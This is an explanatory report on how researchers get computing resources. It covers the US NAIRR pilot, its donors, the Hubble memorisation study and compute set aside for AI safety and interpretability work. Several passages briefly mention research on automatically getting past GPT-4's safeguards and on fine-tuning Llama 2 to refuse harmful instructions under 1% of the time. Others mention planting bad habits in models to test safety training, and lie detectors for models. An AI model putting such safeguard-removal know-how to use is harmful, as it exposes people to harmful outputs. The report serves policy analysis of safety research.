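Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, a rule that would have excluded Connor Leahy, who replicated GPT-2 as a student in Munich. Universities, non-profits and government bodies qualify, as do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most of the machines are open to non-citizens, but all applicants need an institutional email address.

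Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, describe the process:

1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, including an estimate of the computing time needed.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether it is feasible and ready to start, whether the team has the right experience, and whether it really needs the resources.
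3. A committee matches successful projects to machines and may change the amount. Every provider has a representative on it, including the donor companies.
4. The applicant gets a decision within three months and access one to three weeks after that.
5. The team has up to twelve months to use its allocation. It must share its results openly and send in progress reports and a final report.

Reviewers check the arithmetic closely. Michael and Middelkoop praise a request for 50,000 GPU-hours to cover 200 training runs. The applicants had measured 500 hours per run on Nvidia's A100 chip and knew that the newer H100 was about twice as fast. Michael and Middelkoop criticise another request for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, because the earlier experiments it mentioned had taken 2,000 at most. People who have never used such a machine can apply for a smaller start-up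 allocation of up to three months to collect the measurements for a full request. Reviewers decide on start-up applications within two weeks.

NAIRR provides no money for the research itself. Applicants need another source of funding for salaries.

### Who supplies the chips

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists the government-funded machines. Five of them have 1,360 H100-class GPUs in total, and others have older chips. If all 1,360 ran at the speed of Karpathy's GPUs and did nothing else, they could train Marin 32B in about three weeks. But they are at five different sites and have many other users.

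Nvidia pledged $30 million, the largest company pledge for which NSF lists a dollar value, and $24 million of that was time on its DGX Cloud service. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and the cloud company Voltage Park pledged a million GPU-hours. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social impact, and Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. EleutherAI, which began with borrowed TPUs, promised 100,000 GPU-hours to help train a model for science.

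Google, also a partner, is listed as contributing licences for Colab (its online programming notebooks), material from its data-science site Kaggle, and a copy of its Data Commons collection of public datasets. TPUs are not on the list. Google Cloud also appears in NAIRR's catalogue, but Dahan marked it "On Pause" in January 2026, along with Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud.

### One allocation: Hubble

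The Hubble project used DGX Cloud before the pause. Its team, led from the University of Southern California, wanted to know when language models memorise private or copyrighted text. This is hard to study in commercial models, because outsiders don't know what text a model was trained on or how often that text was repeated. The team therefore trained its own models in pairs, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with extra passages, such as biographies and book extracts, inserted a known number of times.

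*Hubble* (2025) acknowledges NAIRR grant 240294 and reports using 200,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 64 A100s. The cluster would need about 130 days of continuous running to deliver that many hours, and the four GPUs available to a typical academic would need almost six years. The largest models had 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP per model, roughly two-thirds more than GPT-J. Judging by its number, the grant probably dates from 2024, when the NAIRR Pilot asked in its *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for projects that could finish within six months. Staff at the San Diego centre and Nvidia provided technical support, and members of EleutherAI advised on the training software.

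The team found that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the whole training set. Models also tended to forget passages that appeared early in training and were not repeated. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by using more data and putting sensitive text first. Since the models are open, other researchers can use them to test methods for detecting or removing memorised text. Such safety research requires control over the training data, which credits for a commercial model can't provide.

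### Does it depend too much on the companies?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research organisations that study the social effects of technology, objected to the plan in 2021. They argued that a national resource built on big technology companies' infrastructure would entrench those companies' power, which it was supposed to offset.

The pauses support part of this criticism. By January 2026 a team like Hubble's could not have obtained the same machine, and three of the most important suppliers of AI computing were unavailable to new applicants. Donations also run out, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns that resources may leave the pilot once projects have claimed them.

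However, the government machines remained available. Applicants who want only those machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the companies, which helps protect anyone planning to criticise a donor's product. Dependence on companies is harder to avoid for commercial models, which only their owners can supply. OpenAI's credits for safety research are welcome, but they let the company choose how much outside study of its own models to pay for. NSF could buy such credits with public money, and then at least the company would not decide the amount.

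### Is it too small?

NAIRR is tiny by industry standards. The $249 million budget of the NSF office behind it equals less than eleven hours of Alphabet's capital spending in 2026, and the task force's full $2.6 billion would have covered less than five days. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that user numbers and hardware costs are growing faster than public investment.

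NAIRR can be useful without matching industry's computing resources. Hubble, for example, answered a question about language models using 64 chips for a few months. NAIRR will be little help to academics who want to build a model that competes with the best commercial ones, but most AI research doesn't require building one.

It is less clear whether the resource reaches the universities that need it most. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the top US category for research activity, made up about 71% of users of NSF's national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Those figures predate NAIRR, whose start-up allocations may help. But its reviewers still give credit for experience, which is easier to get at richer universities.

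The figure of 900 teams and educators may also overstate use of the resource, because it counts those whom NAIRR connected with resources, not completed research. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda had received a 25-seat AI workspace for a research group and asked the university for permission to use it, but had no answer after 18 days. This is a single case and did not involve NAIRR, but a similar delay could also affect a cloud allocation with a twelve-month limit. NSF's call does require the new centre to track outcomes such as discoveries and publications.

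### Is it mainly for other sciences?

Another complaint is that NAIRR does more for scientists who use AI than for people who study AI itself. Its official goals are to speed up discovery, train a workforce, widen the use of public and private resources, and "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". The last goal covers much of what safety researchers do, but it shares an item with AI for scientific discovery in the current list of focus areas, and several other items concern applications such as simulation and automation. The new centre's deputy director also describes it as aligned with the Genesis Mission, the White House programme for AI-driven science.

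The first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included work on the safety and security of language models, as well as mapping permafrost and identifying farm pests (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024). One team at the University of Utah received 20,000 hours on a supercomputer to test ways of compressing language models. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes related work there on whether compressed models remain reliable and trustworthy. So NAIRR does support the study of AI, but its headline totals don't separate this research from applied science. Someone could count the projects of each kind using the abstracts NAIRR publishes for every project.

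### How its terms compare with Google's

| | TPU Research Cloud | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone | People at eligible US organisations |
| Who decides | Google | Peer reviewers, then a committee of providers |
| Who can withdraw support | Google | The government, or a company for its own donation |
| What users owe | Shared research, feedback to Google, and compliance with its AI Principles | Open results and reports to NAIRR |

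NAIRR's decisions are more open to scrutiny than those of Google's TPU Research Cloud, and NAIRR users don't have to help a company improve its product. Google's program is more flexible and accepts people whom NAIRR excludes.

Public support may be no safer from interference than corporate support. Brandi Geurkink of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards against both government and corporate influence. In May 2024 the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) listed deepfake detection among the uses of the new computing time. Less than a year later NSF began a mass termination of research grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, and deepfake detection was among the topics affected, according to Government Executive's *The National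 Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The terminations applied to research grants rather than NAIRR allocations, but NAIRR doesn't pay salaries, so a team that loses its grant may have computing time but no staff to use it.

Neither NAIRR's published review criteria nor Google's listed requirements include an assessment of how people could misuse a trained model, and both programs expect users to share their work.

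## Compute reserved for alignment and interpretability research

AI safety researchers can apply to NAIRR, but they compete with applicants from other fields, such as those mapping permafrost or identifying farm pests. Some charities, companies and public funders have therefore set up separate supplies of compute for interpretability and for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. These supplies are small, and the largest one with a published chip count has shrunk.

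### The case for a separate supply

Safety researchers often need to work on large models because some abilities and dangers appear only at that scale. Most people outside the AI companies can't afford to run these models, and the companies' employees can run them only on terms their employer accepts.

There is some evidence that outsiders study models that are too small. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, recorded the largest open-weight model used in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns about 25%, although much better open-weight models had come out by then. The team attributes this partly to the cost and difficulty of running big models. It was building a service to solve that problem, so it had a reason to favour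 this explanation, and researchers may also sensibly try a new method on a small model first. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract about the same service, still attributes the focus on small models to a lack of compute.

The question became more pressing in October 2026, when the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work at these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier for METR, an independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he similarly argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

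Bengio concedes that company staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Outside the companies, his own non-profit, LawZero, is building AI that is meant to be safe by design, and Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the price of Karpathy's GPT-2 run, $200 million would rent roughly 7,600 GPUs for a year if LawZero spent it on nothing else. That is a serious research cluster, although the money equals less than nine hours of Alphabet's capital spending in 2026. Critics of LawZero say that matching the leading models costs so much that its safer design may arrive too late to matter.

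Bengio says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, and doesn't mention chips. This may be right for LawZero, which has hundreds of millions of dollars, but few other employers of safety researchers have that much. People who leave a company also lose access to the internals of its unreleased models, which they can't buy.

### What interpretability work needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model with 70 billion parameters represents the difference between true and false statements. The researcher runs a million tokens of text through the model and records its internal activity. By the rule of thumb for running a model, this takes:

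2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A single GPU as fast as Karpathy's could do that much arithmetic in less than five minutes. The difficulty is fitting the model into memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 140 GB, and a typical research GPU holds 80 GB, so the researcher needs at least two. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger open-weight model from Meta, fills 810 GB and needs at least eleven. Rounding the parameters to fewer digits saves memory but slightly changes the model under study.

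Recordings of a model's activations can take up more space than its weights. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 80 layers, and each layer represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Saving all these numbers for a million tokens would take about 1.3 terabytes, nine times the size of the model, so researchers usually save only the layers they care about.

None of this hardware helps with a closed model, because its owner keeps the weights private. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that even with open weights, some questions about a model's internal mechanisms also require the training data or code.

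Safety experiments that train models are another matter. Researchers may want to plant a bad habit in a model and see whether safety training removes it, or to vary the training data and see what changes, as the Hubble team did. The costs differ enormously:

| Experiment | FLOP | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 million tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
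| Fine-tune that model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 30 |
| Train one of Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models from scratch | 2.4 × 10²² | 170,000 |
| Train the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 45 million |

Even for fine-tuning, memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The standard method stores several extra numbers for every parameter during training, typically bringing the total to 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.1 terabytes for this model. That takes at least fourteen 80 GB chips. Methods that use less memory freeze the original model and train a small add-on. Arithmetic becomes the main obstacle only when researchers train a model from scratch or continue training it for a very long time.

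### What safety researchers can get in 2026

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lends time on its own cluster. Its *Compute Cluster* page listed 256 A100 GPUs in 2025, but only 80 by November 2026. If the remaining chips have 80 GB each, as the 256 did, the cluster can still hold several copies of Llama 3.1 405B. But training the 70-billion-parameter model in the table would take the whole cluster around ten years.

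The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has also limited who can use its compute cluster. The cluster is for machine learning safety research, and anyone working on another subject must explain how their project would improve safety. In the spring of 2025, the form *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* was closed to new requests and described the programme as mainly for professors. Later that year, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

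The cluster has a good record. CAIS lists dozens of papers that used it, on subjects including:

- An automatic method for getting past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models.
- A lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and judges from the answers.
- The discovery that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

Some of the other work has a looser connection to AI safety, such as detecting malware on Android phones.

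The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lends access to models instead of machines. The National Science Foundation supports it with a $9 million grant, according to Northeastern University, which runs it. Its director is David Bau, who earlier helped to locate where GPT-J stores facts, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists GPT-J among the models on offer, along with Llama 3.1 405B. An experiment works like this:

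1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names the internal values to read or change.
2. NDIF's software, NNsight, turns the code into a compact description of the experiment and sends it to a server.
3. The server carries out those steps while running a copy of the model that it has already loaded.
4. The researcher receives only the values the code asked to save.

In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in a small Llama model to a high value and prompted it with "The truth is the". The change made the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

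Sharing one loaded copy of a model among many users takes fewer chips than lending each of them a machine. An experiment may last a fraction of a second, and someone who borrows a machine must load a private copy and leave the chips idle between experiments. Access is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The main drawback is that users depend on NDIF's choice of models. Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, and findings from it may not hold for the best models of 2026.

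Companies have begun to offer something similar for training. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released its own open-weight models, offered grants for safety research on open-weight models. Each grant provides up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests, among other projects, testing whether fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems without making it much better at attacking them.

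Other schemes are smaller or have different conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives doctoral students $7,000 a year to cover both conferences and compute. Spent entirely on compute, that would rent a machine like Karpathy's for about twelve days. Through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the Foresight Institute offers compute, grants and offices in San Francisco and Berlin, but it prefers people who will work there in person.

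Unlike these programmes, the AI companies can offer access to their own best models. Anthropic advertised residencies of six weeks to six months in late 2026, with access to frontier models, a mentor, a compute budget and pay equivalent to $350,000–500,000 a year. Residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline. This kind of work can also benefit outsiders. An earlier fellowship at the company produced Petri, a model-auditing tool that anyone can use.

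OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further, saying the company would give outside safety evaluators "employee level" access. In November, Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

### Could compute for safety do harm?

A cluster lent for safety research can train any model that fits on it. The small size of these programmes limits the danger, since nobody is going to build a leading model in secret on 80 A100s. Removing a model's safeguards is much cheaper, though. One team that used the CAIS cluster spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Llama 2, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, and cut the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1%. Someone with worse intentions could do the same work through any of the programmes above that allow training. But they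 could also rent the chips with a credit card, so refusing a researcher free chips would do very little to prevent it.

The more difficult objection is that safety research may make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT. It made models better at following instructions, which is good for safety, but also made them far more useful and profitable. Interpretability research could likewise improve both safety and capability if engineers learn how to build better models by understanding existing ones.

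According to the Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects*, the organisation doesn't pursue work that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. A compute lender could sensibly adopt the same test, for example by asking whether a method still helps when general ability stays the same. But the test is hard to apply before the research is done, and it can't control what other people later do with the results. The best argument for funding such work anyway is that companies already spend vastly more on capabilities. A small programme is therefore unlikely to speed them up much and may add a good deal to the much smaller body of independent safety research, though this argument gets weaker as the programmes grow.

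Publication adds to both problems. The paper on getting past GPT-4's safeguards warned developers about a weakness and showed everyone else how to exploit it. The owner of a closed model can respond by changing the model or its filters. But *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall it or make its users install a fix. Lenders could reduce the risk by letting researchers warn developers first and withhold the most dangerous details. Even Google's sharing rule doesn't require researchers to release a trained model.

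A few academics question whether universities should try to keep up with companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities can't compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and checking whether others can reproduce it. This is a good argument against spending public money on a university rival to GPT-6, but a much weaker one against compute for safety research, because checking a company's claims about a model usually means running the model, and often looking inside it. Chesterman and Loy themselves worry that universities find it increasingly hard to examine proprietary systems.

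### Comparing the forms of access

| Form of access | Research it allows | Misuse it allows | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chips | Anything that fits, including training new models | Training harmful models or removing safeguards, often unseen by the lender | The lender |
| Hosted open-weight models | Reading and changing a model's internals, and some light training | Little that a downloaded copy wouldn't allow, and the host can watch for it | The host |
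| Credits for closed models | Tests of behaviour | Harmful requests that get past the company's filters | The company |
| Work inside a lab | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | Theft of weights or secrets, and use of the findings to build stronger products | The company, which can also limit publication |

For most interpretability research, hosted models look like the best value. They remove the memory problem, one set of chips serves many people, and NDIF offers only models that a determined user could already download. Projects like Hubble that train models from scratch still need direct access to chips, and a lender has more reason to screen these projects.

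Credits for closed models are the only way for most outsiders to test the most capable systems, but they are the weakest option for science because companies change their models and retire old ones. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the models. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them.

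Combining the second and third forms might work better than either alone. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NDIF as a middle way between open and closed models, since researchers can probe a model's internals without holding a copy of it. So far NDIF has used this method for models that anyone can download. If a company offered it for a closed model, outsiders could do interpretability research on the most capable systems, and the company could still block misuse. This would appeal to researchers who share Bengio's position. He said in the 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that his group benefits from open-weight models, but that nobody can stop bad actors from using them once they become dangerous. However, the company would still decide who gets access, and it might fear that outsiders could use the recorded internals to copy its model.

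### Steering the compute that labs already have

These programmes are all tiny beside the labs' own computing power, so some people would rather redirect a share of that. In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, its share of OpenAI's total would have shrunk as the company grew.

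The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and never came close to providing the 20%. Outsiders could not check this at the time because OpenAI published no account of how it divided its chips.

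Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can use AI chips to see who is building powerful AI, enforce rules, and steer compute towards beneficial uses such as safety research. This is possible because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such policies could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

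By 2026 the proposals had become much more specific. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to transparent safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how outsiders could check:

1. Each company logs every job on its chips, with details such as the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the user and the model.
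2. It adjusts the hours for the power of each chip and classifies each job as capabilities research or something else.
3. It publishes the totals.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one. They admit that companies would have strong reasons to cheat and that the basic version of their proposal could not reliably verify a slowdown. They believe additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety research, which can be difficult for work such as human feedback training.

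Researchers also disagree about which uses should give up compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking chips from capabilities research delays new capabilities, but taking them from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the lab develops capabilities at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research.

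That result, which seems to count against slowing down, depends on the model's setup. Gan's regulator must keep customers' losses within a budget and meet a deadline for every new capability, so the model rules out a long pause by assumption. The percentages come from assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk, a rate nobody has measured. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

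Even a well-enforced quota would leave the labs in charge of the research. A company could meet the quota by studying the safety problems that matter most to its products, and outsiders who wanted to study other problems would still need their own chips and models.
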